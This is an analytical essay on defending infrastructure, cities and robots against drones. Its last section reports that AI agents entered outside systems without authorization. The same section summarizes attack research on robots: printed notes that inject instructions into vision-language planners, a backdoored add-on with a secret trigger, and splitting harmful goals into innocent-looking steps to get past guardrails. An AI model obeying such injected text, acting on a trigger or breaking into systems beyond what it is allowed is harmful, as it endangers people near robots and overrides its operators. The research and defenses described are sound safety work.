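Hardening also gives the attacker a reason to look for less protected targets. In the autumn of 2025 Russia stepped up its attacks on small regional and railway substations, few of which had any protection. The regional companies are funded by a regulated tariff that includes no money for shelters, and Kharchenko claims that a director who built one anyway would go to prison. The government then paid for shelters at more than 100 regional sites, most of which cost 60 million to 63 million hryvnias, about half the price of Ukrenergo's. In March 2026 it allocated another 12.85 billion hryvnias for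 209 sites, and one substation in the Sumy region was still running after 60 drone strikes, according to SARDI's *Digest* (2026), the Restoration Agency's newsletter. The agency had aimed to finish 120 small sites by March. In July, SARDI reported that 90 percent of just over 100 structures near the front were complete.

Shelters can therefore protect every site that has one while the total damage to the grid stays high. Forcing the attacker onto smaller targets still has some value, since regional companies' transformers are much easier to replace, according to Kharchenko.

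### Nets over roads

Defenders can't put roads under concrete, so in Ukraine they hang nets over them. A net catches an FPV drone or makes it explode several meters from the vehicle, where a small warhead does much less damage than on contact. Nets would do little against a 200 kg Shahed.

Officials in Kherson, near the front, have covered about 270 km of road with nets, according to *The winter war* (Popova, 2026), an article for The Insider that Lebanon24 summarized in Arabic. A regional official said Russia may send up to 5,000 drones at the city in a week, or about 700 a day. If the nets are 10 meters wide, they cover less than 3 square kilometers, so they protect routes through the area rather than the city itself.

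Officials publish the length of the nets but not the number of drones they stop. The International Energy Agency says that nets, sandbags and concrete, combined with air defense, have repelled some attacks on energy sites, but it doesn't separate the effect of the nets. Kherson has nets, but only about 63,000 of its 283,000 prewar residents remain, and one district went 14 days without electricity. These conditions don't prove that the nets failed, because Russia also drops guided bombs on the city, and supply trucks might not get through at all without nets.

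### Bombers parked in the open

In June 2025, Ukraine's Spiderweb operation used 117 drones to attack Russian bombers parked in the open. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage. Russia's defense ministry acknowledged only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases. US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10 of them.

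In *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, security technologist Schneier (2025) asks why anyone would keep building such aircraft if $35,000 worth of drones can destroy $7 billion worth of them. He reached the $35,000 by assuming that each drone cost $300. Just Security put the drones at $117,000, and neither figure includes the cost of planning the operation or getting the drones into Russia. Even at $1 million, the attack would have cost far less than the damage it did.

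But the raid is stronger evidence for sheltering bombers than for giving them up. Suppose a shelter big enough for a bomber costs $20 million, several times the price of one for a transformer. Sheltering 41 aircraft would cost $820 million, or about 12 percent of the damage Ukraine claimed. If shelters prevented all of that damage, they would be worth building at a one-in-eight chance of such a raid, or about one in four if the damage was half what Ukraine claimed. However, a shelter protects a bomber only while it is inside, and the bomber has to come out to be useful.

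Satellite images taken in the weeks after the raid showed that Russia had moved some bombers to more distant bases. Moving them makes sense as a defense against drones launched from Ukraine, but less so against drones that arrive by truck, since one of the bases Ukraine hit was more than 4,000 km from the Ukrainian border.

### Data centers and the limits of dispersal

Early in the Iran war of 2026, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third data center, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone that landed nearby. The company reported damage to the buildings and their power supply, and from the water used to put out fires (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). The strikes interrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

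Cloud companies already keep copies of data and services at several sites, so that when one fails the others take over. If each of three sites has a 1 percent chance of being down on a given day, and the failures are unrelated, all three are down on one day in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker strikes all three on the same day. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that damage to several sites at once defeated Amazon's normal backup arrangements.

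Dispersal over a greater distance worked better. Amazon told customers to move to its data centers in other parts of the world, which Iran wasn't attacking. This works for data, which can cross an ocean in seconds. A city has to make its heat nearby, but it can spread production across many small plants. Zhytomyr, west of Kyiv, avoided widespread blackouts in the winter of 2025–26, and residents credit a dispersed power network inherited from Soviet military factories.

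Iran struck the Bahrain site again some weeks later, and another strike in early April put several parts of the network completely out of service. Amazon then expected to need several months to restore normal operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

### Spare parts and fast repair

Repair times at other sites have ranged from days to never.

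| What drones and missiles damaged | Time to recover | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply of one Kherson district | 14 days | Lebanon24 |
| A large transformer | months to replace | Aris |
| Amazon's Gulf data centers | several months expected | Tom's Hardware |
| 9 GW of Ukrainian power plants | 3.5 GW partially restored within about five months | Ministry of Energy |
| Kherson's thermal power plant | closed as beyond repair | OSW |

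The Kherson plant closed after strikes in late December 2025, according to *A devastating blow to Kyiv's energy infrastructure* (2025), an analysis by the Polish state think tank OSW. OSW also reports that in one attack around that time, about 25 of 519 drones hit their targets and 11 of 40 missiles got past the defenses.

For a site that an attacker hits again and again, the share of time it works is

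U / (U + R),

where U is the average time it runs between damaging hits and R is the average repair time. A power unit that runs for two months and then needs four months of repair works a third of the time. Cutting repairs to two months raises that to half, and so does halving the number of hits. Raising the interception rate from 90 to 95 percent halves the hits, so it is worth exactly as much to this site as repairing it twice as fast.

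Spare parts are the most direct way to shorten repairs. Ukrenergo raised €725 million from abroad and spent part of it on reserve equipment, including autotransformers. Regional companies have hardly any reserves. DTEK's chief executive told the Kyiv Independent that the company used to struggle to find parts because Ukrainian equipment follows different specifications from most of Europe's, but that it now gets compatible parts made in Ukraine and Turkey (*Inside a Ukrainian power plant caught in cycle of Russian destruction*). Popova reports that DTEK spent more than 7.6 billion hryvnias, about $170 million, on plant repairs, fuel storage and maintenance in the first half of 2026.

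Air-raid alerts slow repairs. When a Kyiv Independent reporter spent six hours at a DTEK plant in November 2026, she and the workers were in a bunker for more than an hour of that time. A transformer the workers had repaired earlier in the year was by then good only for scrap. One of the plant's department heads said Russia lets a repaired unit run for a little while and then tries to destroy it again. Where that happens, faster repair also gives the attacker a target sooner, so the repaired equipment needs air defense or concrete protection.

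### Protecting people

A transformer can stay in a protective enclosure for years, but people have to leave their shelters to work, buy food and go to school. The useful measure for people is how many hours a day they can spend in a shelter and still keep a society running.

Ukraine is building shelters for short stays that people can reach quickly. Kherson has placed 439 mobile shelters in public areas. In Hostomel, near Kyiv, builders are working on an underground sports complex of 2,100 square meters that will shelter up to 1,212 people. That is 1.7 square meters per person, enough to sit out an alert but not to live in. Ordinary apartment buildings protect people much less, and several on the Restoration Agency's repair list lost whole sections to a single missile.

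Alerts in the Chernihiv region last 13.5 hours a day on average, Sukhomlyn said. People who obeyed every alert would have only 10.5 hours a day outside a shelter. To keep working during long alerts, Kyiv in effect accepts some risk from drones. Since September 10, 2026, it has used a yellow alert for drones, during which most businesses may stay open, and a red one for missiles. Schools must still stop lessons during a yellow alert, and those without underground classrooms have moved online.

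Ukraine's supplies are harder to shelter than its people. Russia began systematically attacking the warehouses of large supermarket chains in the summer of 2026, and some goods ran short in August before deliveries partly recovered by mid-September. The Ukrainian government advised companies to move their warehouses underground. Apartment buildings also need electricity for water, heating and elevators, but only about 2,000 of Kyiv's more than 10,000 apartment buildings have residents' associations that can buy and run backup equipment.

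Ukraine has kept going under partial protection for more than four years, which is the best evidence that a society can do so for a long time. It had foreign money and equipment, open borders to the west, and regions that Russia attacked less often. The government estimates that preparing its power grid, heating and water for the winter of 2026–27 will cost 278 billion hryvnias (€5.4 billion), roughly 3 percent of a year's economic output, and is asking international partners for part of it. A country attacked everywhere at once, without outside help, would have to pay for all of this itself and make its own transformers. In Kherson, where the attacks are heaviest, more than three-quarters of the residents have left.

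## Could peacetime defenses stop a small group using AI-directed drones?

Cities at peace don't hang nets over their roads, and few have gun crews or radar watching for drones. The Future of Life Institute's short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) started a public dispute over what a few people with AI-guided drones could do in such a city. It shows drones about the size of a cookie that recognize a face, fly up to the person's head and set off an explosive charge. In the film, terrorists get hold of the drones, and mass killings follow around the world. The institute, a nonprofit, made the film to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons.

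Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered a month later in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) carries the opening of his article, which calls the film "very much science fiction". According to the passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he thought the film relied on four assumptions:

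- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defense against such drones exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these somewhere between questionable and "completely fanciful". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But he disagreed with the film mainly about scale, and conceded that nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody could prevent them from driving cars into crowds.

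Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who appears at the end of the film, replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reproduces part of their reply. They argue that if a person has to supervise each weapon, the number of people available limits the size of an attack. Autonomous weapons need no supervisors, so a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers", and they therefore consider such weapons potential weapons of mass destruction. The World Economic Forum essay *Robots in war* (2016) calls a weapon scalable if its user can increase its impact just by having many more of it.

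Autonomy removes one limit on the size of an attack, but to launch thousands of drones, a small group would still have to buy, arm and move them without anyone noticing.

### Scharre's assumptions since 2018

Drone production since then supports what Russell and his coauthors argued about mass production. They noted that the Switchblade, an American antipersonnel drone with a 0.6-meter wingspan, was already being mass-produced. Ukraine alone now builds millions of FPV drones a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* estimates that autonomous weapons could kill for as little as hundreds of dollars per person. An FPV drone with terminal guidance falls in that range, at about $570 per hit by the earlier calculation, though not every hit kills. But these drones are much larger than the ones in the film, and armies have used them mostly against soldiers and vehicles.

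Scharre was right that defenses exist, and the nets over Kherson's roads resemble his chicken wire. But a defense may not be in place where a drone arrives, and several hundred long-range drones get through even Ukraine's defenses every month.

His third assumption matters less than it seemed to in 2017, because armed groups no longer need military-grade drones; they buy commercial ones and adapt them. The fourth assumption, that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks, matters most for a city at peace.

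### What armed groups have done with drones

Armed groups' use of drones has spread quickly. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by an organization that records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in attacks at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. More than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups happen in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Groups there include Hamas and the Houthis, which are much larger and better supplied than a terrorist cell.

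Mexico is a closer example of a criminal group using shop-bought drones. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes a study by NCITE, an American center for research on terrorism, which found 221 incidents with weaponized drones there between 2021 and 2025. Only 27 of them, about one in eight, were fatal, and they killed 77 people, an average of about three per attack.

Colombia's defense ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. Another count, cited by The Guardian, lists 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Both counts rose steeply, but the ministry's 2025 total is more than twice as high, so comparisons between countries are of little use unless the same organization counted the attacks. Most of the attacks targeted police, army patrols and rival armed groups.

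The most detailed record comes from the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, collected 245 drone incidents by armed groups in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of them. Even at heavily funded military sites, defenders let drones through without engaging them. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost triple the 2024 number. The two counts probably use different definitions, because otherwise most of the 245 incidents would have to fall in the ten months of the study period outside 2024 and 2025.

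The largest attack in that record is the best evidence on Scharre's fourth assumption. On March 11, 2026, the Azawad Liberation Front, a rebel group in northern Mali, claimed to have sent about 25 drones in two waves at a military camp beside Gao airport. A Russian short-range missile system intercepted most of the first wave but failed against the second. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm, though they note it doesn't meet the stricter NATO and US Department of Homeland Security definitions, which require drones to act autonomously and communicate in flight.

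A non-state group can now launch a coordinated attack with dozens of drones, which counts against Scharre's argument. But the rebels took about 20 months to reach that point after their predecessor coalition's first strike, and they were fighting a war in a region where they could train and store equipment. Lyammouri and Milnes find that the ability shown in any one strike reflects months to years of preparation. They also conclude from their modeling that the number of drones these groups own, not their ability to use them, is probably what keeps them from more damaging attacks. If so, software that flies the drones would not remove the main limit.

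Knowledge of how to use drones spreads faster than stocks of drones. The time one Sahelian group takes to copy another's methods has shrunk to as little as two months, and skilled people can travel to help other groups. After an Islamic State affiliate attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, in January 2026, ACLED noted that the fighters in a video spoke a language more common around Lake Chad. It suggested that experienced drone operators from a sister group there may have helped.

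There is little evidence that AI flew any of these drones. In Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, analyst Rida Lyammouri says that armed groups use AI tools offline to write training material, produce images and draft press releases. He also says such tools can help drones evade detection and jamming, but this is one analyst's account and includes no count of attacks in which it happened. The 2026 study by Lyammouri and Milnes attributes the Azawad rebels' precision to skilled operators and better scouting. It estimates that the share of attacks flown by people with only basic skills fell from 71 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025, so pilots in the region were improving quickly through ordinary practice.

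### Two plots in countries at peace

In June 2026 the FBI arrested five men over an alleged plot to attack a cage-fighting show on the White House grounds. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* says they planned to set off explosives carried by small drones to force the audience out, then shoot people as they fled. Prosecutors later charged eight men together, and the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026) lists the president and vice president among the intended victims. These allegations had not yet gone to trial.

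The plan called for 15 people in five teams, each with a sniper, a lookout and a drone operator. The budget for drones and explosive charges was $1,300, which at Ukrainian prices would buy three or four FPV drones and leave nothing for the charges. The alleged organizer told the others that he had one drone and was working on more. AP's *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* (2026) notes that the court records don't make clear how close the group was to being able to act. Neither Justice Department account mentions AI.

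No counter-drone system helped stop the plot. WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026) reports that the parents of a 19-year-old suspect told police he was about to leave home to meet people he knew from the internet. He had spent about $3,000 of his graduation money on guns, ammunition and other gear. The FBI learned of the threat on June 10, and the show took place on June 14.

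The arrests before and during that weekend missed three suspects. Agents caught two of them about a week later and the eighth suspect, whom prosecutors describe as one of the snipers, in July. He had allegedly arranged another ride to Washington after losing contact with the arrested teenager. If the rest of the group had been better organized, the tip might not have been enough, and the counter-drone crews at the White House would have had to stop the attack.

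In September 2026 a farmer near RAF Fairford, a British airbase that American bombers were using, called the police about a group of men with several white vans. AFP's *US charges three ‘Iranian operatives’ over UK airbase plot* reports that some of the vans contained barrels of fuel and that one of the accused had paid for metal objects to serve as shrapnel. It mentions no drones. The United States withdrew its B-1 bombers from the base after the incident, so the alleged plotters had an effect without carrying out an attack. A group that can reach its target by road may not need drones, and Scharre's comparison with cars still applies.

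Both plots were discovered because somebody noticed the people involved. But this record is biased, because only plots that police discover end up in court, and police are more likely to discover careless groups.

### Who may stop a drone

Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights on the first day of Russia's invasion in 2022, so a gun crew there can assume that anything unannounced in the sky is military. In a country at peace, airliners, medical helicopters, delivery drones and hobby aircraft are also flying, and nearly everything a sensor picks up is harmless.

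Hardly any airspace has sensors made for small drones. In late 2024 Americans sent the FBI more than 5,000 reports of drones, most of them from around New Jersey. Federal agencies found about 100 worth pursuing, and said people had seen lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. A dense sensor network could have identified most of these objects within minutes.

The law also limits who may stop a drone. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a stadium guard who shoots one down risks up to 20 years in prison under the statute against sabotaging aircraft. The Communications Act forbids jamming. Congress made exceptions for the military and the Energy Department, and in 2018 for the Justice Department and Homeland Security. In December 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense bill, extended them to state and local police and prison authorities. Their officers must first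 complete federal training and may use only approved equipment. Private owners of stadiums and power stations still have to rely on the authorities.

The European Union has common rules for flying drones, but each member state decides who may bring one down. Who may do so often depends on whether the police, the army or an airport operator is responsible for the place. In October 2025 Germany's cabinet backed a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down.

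Even police with full legal power to stop drones have to consider the people below, because bullets, debris or the drone itself will fall on them. The defense can also disrupt air traffic as much as an attack would, as anti-drone lasers did over El Paso.

Defenders in peacetime would also have less time to react. A Ukrainian crew may have half an hour's warning of a Shahed, but an FPV drone launched 1 km from a crowd arrives in 33 seconds. If tracking, identifying and deciding take 30 seconds, as assumed earlier, defenders have three seconds left to stop it, even with sensors already on site and an officer present who may lawfully use a weapon. If a city had to send for a team, the team would arrive too late.

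Faster software would help with the 30 seconds, but it makes mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a city's sensors pick up 10,000 drones a year and one of them is an attacker. A program that catches 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless drones would raise about 100 false alarms. If the program were allowed to fire by itself, it would bring down about 100 harmless drones over the city. Having an officer check each alarm would use up the time the software saved.

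### Airports and stadiums

On September 22, 2025, drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for almost four hours. Oslo's airport closed the same night, and Munich's stopped flights on two consecutive nights in early October. Danish police described the operator as capable but did not name anyone at the time. They said they chose not to shoot because the airport was full of passengers, aircraft and fuel.

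An airport is an easy target for someone who only wants to disrupt it, because controllers have to stop traffic as soon as they believe a drone is near the runway. The operator doesn't need explosives, AI or even an accurate flight. At Gatwick, outside London, drone sightings in December 2018 disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers, and the police never established who was responsible. Better sensors would help more than better weapons, because they could shorten a closure by showing controllers that a sighting was false or that the drone had gone.

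Public events are easier to defend than airports because organizers know the place and hours in advance, and can move radars, jammers and trained officers there. A flight ban also makes threats easier to identify. American rules ban drones within three nautical miles (5.6 km) of large stadiums during major league games. If sensors detect an FPV drone at that boundary, police have about three minutes before it reaches the stadium, and they already know that it is there either illegally or by mistake.

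The United States followed this principle in preparing for the 2026 World Cup. The federal government set aside $500 million in grants for state and local counter-drone work and directed the first $250 million to the 11 states that hosted matches and to the Washington area. That first $250 million comes to about $3.2 million for each of the 78 matches played in the United States, though the money was also meant to benefit other events and the equipment remains in use afterward. The FBI trained police from the host cities at a center in Alabama.

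Protection on this scale works for a few dozen events, but it does nothing for a street market or a school sports day, which an attacker can choose instead. Even in Mutzari and colleagues' model of a defended city, most neighborhoods had no drone on guard, and a real city on an ordinary day has none. Protecting prominent events still has value because some attackers want a particular victim or a television audience. The men accused over the White House show, for example, had picked what must have been one of the best-guarded places in the country.

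### Stopping the attack before the launch

Registration and remote identification are the most visible controls on drones. In the United States, owners have to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams, and since March 2024 regulators have enforced a rule that these drones broadcast their identity, their position and their control station's position. The European Union has similar requirements for most drones on the market. These rules won't stop attackers, who can ignore them.

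Identity broadcasts help police rule out harmless drones. If 200 drones fly near an event and 190 of them broadcast a valid identity, police need to look closely at only ten, and false alarms fall in the same proportion. The broadcasts also let officers find and talk to a careless hobbyist, which is the right response in most cases.

Controls on explosives limit the harm a drone can do. A quadcopter without an explosive charge can injure the person it hits, but it can't cause a massacre. Buyers of explosives in the United States need a federal license or permit. In the European Union, a regulation that has applied since February 2021 bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations without a license, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Armed groups in the Sahel have ready access to military warheads that a cell in Ohio lacks,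 which probably explains more of the difference in harm than any gap in flying skill.

Restricting drone parts is much less promising. Motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers also go into racing drones, toys and farm equipment, and factories make them by the million. A government could require sellers to report unusually large orders, as the European rule does for chemicals. That might expose a group that wants 1,000 drones, but it would do little against one that wants four.

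Police have the best record so far. They work from tips, informants and online chats, and can act weeks before a drone is in the air. Long preparation gives them more chances to discover a plot. The teenager told investigators that the men charged over the White House plot began talking to one another in about March, so his parents or anyone in the chat groups had three months to notice something.

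### What AI would change for a small group

Walsh, Russell and Tegmark, in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, warn of cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously. For that to happen, AI would have to reduce the skill attackers need, increase the number of drones they can use, and improve their chance of staying secret.

AI helps a small group most by reducing the skill it needs. At the hit rates CSIS reported from Ukraine, about four out of five FPV drones would hit with terminal guidance, compared with about one without it. Novices probably fly worse than soldiers, so they might gain even more. But those rates come from attacks on military targets, with guidance that Ukrainian companies had developed for the purpose, and nobody has published a rate for amateurs. A chatbot could also answer some of the questions that a group used to need an experienced member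 to answer.

The **number** of drones a group can launch depends less on AI. President Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones in Ukraine's Spiderweb operation had its own pilot, and that the planning took more than 18 months. Software could replace the pilots, but not the people who smuggled the drones across Russia or the intelligence service that ran the operation. If five people wanted to launch 1,000 drones, and each drone took two hours to assemble, arm and test, the preparation would take all five of them ten weeks of full-time work. At $400 each, the drones alone would cost $400,000. The group would also need storage space and enough explosive for 1,000 charges, the purchase most likely to attract attention.

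A small group cannot field thousands of drones, but even 20 or 30 could cause a disaster in an unprotected crowd. The Gao attack used about 25. An ordinary public square has no interceptors, and Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that a site with an integrated defense, the second-highest level of equipment in their simulation, keeps about six ready. If all six hit, the other 19 of 25 drones would get through unless they were jammed.

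**Secrecy** improves if AI lets the group be smaller. The table shows the chance that at least one member gives the plot away, through a worried parent, an informant or a careless message. It assumes that the members' risks are equal and independent.

| People in the plot | Chance of exposure at 5% each | Chance of exposure at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
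| 15 | 54% | 79% |

The White House plan called for 15 people. Replacing the five drone operators with software would have cut this to ten and lowered the chance of exposure from 79 to 65 percent at the higher risk. The gain would have been modest because the plan would still have needed snipers and lookouts. But two people who used only drones and let software do everything between launch and impact would have about a 20 percent chance of exposure, and police would have few conversations to intercept.

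Such a pair would leave other traces. If they asked a commercial chatbot for help, the company could refuse or report them. They could avoid this by running a model on their own computer, which may be why the Sahelian groups work offline. But they would still have to get explosives, test them out of earshot, learn from failures without an experienced colleague, drive the drones to the launch site and prepare them by hand. For a large attack, two people would have to repeat most of this work many times, so the smallest and most secret groups are the least able to use the unlimited numbers of drones that Russell and his coauthors feared.

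## Can drones, robots and defense networks be protected from takeover?

Attackers who take over existing machines don't have to buy, assemble or transport them, which is the work that limits a small group. In early 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal accidentally took over thousands of robot vacuums. He wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a game controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Software engineer creates international security incident over vacuum cleaner control* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that his login also worked on almost 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, including their cameras and microphones.

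At $400 each, 7,000 FPV drones would cost $2.8 million. Azdoufal reached 7,000 robot vacuums for the price of one, but a robot vacuum can't do much physical harm. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 meters per second carries about 0.2 joules of energy. A 50 kg robot dog running at 3 meters per second carries 225 joules, enough to injure someone severely, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026).

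AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorization several times in 2026, as Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes. But Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, notes that such events have so far stayed in cyberspace.

### Ways into a machine

Makers can often update their machines' software or connect to them remotely. An attacker who took over the service they use for this could command every machine connected to it. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), from the security research group AHA!, describes an undocumented remote-control service in the Unitree Go1, a consumer robot dog. The service gave complete control of the robot to Unitree and anyone else with the right key. The one key known to work has since been revoked, and AHA! encouraged owners to remove the service.

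Remote-control accounts caused the DJI case and a similar one at SharkNinja. Each Shark vacuum has a digital certificate that identifies it to the company's cloud service, and the service let anyone holding one vacuum's certificate send commands to others. A researcher known as tokay0 demonstrated this on two vacuums he had bought, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). An attacker first needed physical access to one vacuum but could do the rest remotely, according to Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*. Owners couldn't fix the flaw because it was in the company's cloud service.

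Wireless links let in nearby attackers. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme showed that he could take full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid over Bluetooth without a password. He says a hacked G1 could pass the attack on to the next one in range, though he tested this only on two robots in one room.

Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published an advisory in July 2026 about a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Someone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could steer it without logging in and stop the real operator from regaining control. The agency had published an advisory on three other flaws in the same robot nine months earlier.

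| Machine | Machines reached or seen | Repair | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | almost 7,000 reached | DJI issued a fix | TechCentral.ie; OECD |
| Shark vacuums | 2 tested; about 674,000 seen that seemed to accept commands | fixed in the cloud service in July 2026, four months after the company learned of it | Modern Robotics & A.I.; Digital Trends |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 2 tested | cloud flaw fixed in July 2026; robot software released in September reportedly fixes the rest | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
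| Robot dog in the Spanish advisory | no count | none reported | INCIBE |

OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports the DJI repair. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reports that nobody had publicly confirmed a software fix for the G1 when Laflamme published his findings. He has not checked the September release himself.

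The large Shark number counts vacuums whose responses suggested they would accept commands. Tokay0 didn't try to control them. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw, and INCIBE lists no known attacks using the flaws described in its July advisory. These findings show what a capable attacker could do, but provide little evidence of how often anyone tries.

Attackers can exploit most known flaws in robots from a distance. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Of the 1,134 records the group had assessed, 79 percent describe attacks over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe attacks that require touching the hardware. The group found confirmed fixes for 90 percent of the flaws in AI software but for only half of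 the 255 flaws specific to robots. It judged that 81 of those 255 could seriously affect people's physical safety. The figures don't separate drones from other robots.

Attackers can also use a hacked robot to reach other systems. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a commercial humanoid that sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They also showed that an AI agent running on the robot could prepare attacks on other computers. Yet they called its security the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found both real protections and critical flaws.

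### Robots that follow written instructions

An attacker may not need to break into a robot steered by a language model to control it. The model processes images from the robot's camera and can mistake the words on a sign for an order. Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, reports that the instruction can also arrive through speech, a web page or a QR code.

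In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a printed note could redirect a robot arm assigned to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They showed three models photographs of the table with a note in the scene and asked them to plan the arm's next move. Across 5,670 trials, which included controls with a harmless note, the attacker's notes redirected GPT-4o 27 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29 percent and Qwen3-VL 5 percent. When a note succeeded, the model nearly always mentioned it in its reasoning, so it had read the note and acted on it.

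Clearer orders didn't help. The notes redirected Gemini 41 percent of the time when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, and 21 percent when the operator just told it to put a fruit in the blue basket. The experiment tested the models' plans without moving a robot arm, and the models were no longer the newest, so the rates may not apply to current robots.

The company RoboCurve tested whether newer models refuse dangerous orders. It gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control of two robot arms and told them to do things like stab a baby-sized doll or pour water into a toaster, according to Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026). The models tried to obey in 27 percent of trials with ordinary camera images, about 88 percent with blurred images, and 97 percent with images altered to hide the danger.

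A model that sees an apple has no reason to refuse to cut it, so the 97 percent figure is weak evidence of poor judgment. But it does mean that a model's good judgment offers little protection against someone who controls its camera image. The 27 percent figure reflects worse on the models themselves, because they could see what the objects were.

Attackers can also plant the instruction before the robot is sold. Many service robots use a ready-made model with add-ons from other companies. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ-роботів можна запрограмувати на небезпечні дії* (2026) reports that researchers at Binghamton University trained an add-on that worked normally until it received a secret word, then made the robot do dangerous things. Removing the hidden trigger usually ruined the add-on's ability to do ordinary tasks. They tested only open models.

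A printed flyer made a robot dog raise its fists instead of making a heart sign in a VicOne demonstration at the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne sells robot security, and the robot ran a model trained for the show, so the result proves little about robots on the market.

Filters can block many of these attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues found that warning the model to ignore written instructions stopped 75 to 100 percent of the attacks, depending on the model, and that a second check of the plan stopped 85 to 100 percent. Masking all text in the image stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from sorting parcels by their labels.

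A filter that looks only for harmful wording is easier to fool. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a method that breaks a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent, so a filter has to work out what the robot's movements will do.

*From bits to atoms* recommends that the language model never control the motors directly. A simpler program between the model and the motors could accept only certain movements, at certain speeds, in certain places. This would reduce the robot's flexibility, which is the main reason for using a language model. The robot could also still do harm within those limits, for example by taking medicine to the wrong patient. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) deals with hijacking that stays within such limits, and cites research in which false but plausible warnings kept a robot stopped or distracted.

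### Protections and what they cost

Signed updates help prevent attackers from taking over robots through the maker. The maker signs each piece of software with a secret key, and the robot installs it only if the signature is valid. Phones already work this way. The protection fails if someone steals the key, if the maker is hostile, or if the signed software contains a flaw, as Shark's cloud service did. Signing also stops owners from changing the software, so Ukrainian brigades that rework their drones before using them would need their own signing key.

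Giving each machine its own key limits what an attacker can do with a stolen one. Boston Dynamics does this with its robot dog Spot, according to Sabouri, while another maker's robots have shared credentials across a fleet. If DJI's servers had checked which vacuum each login belonged to, Azdoufal would have controlled only his own. Separate keys are one of the cheapest protections, since the maker mostly has to record which key belongs to which machine.

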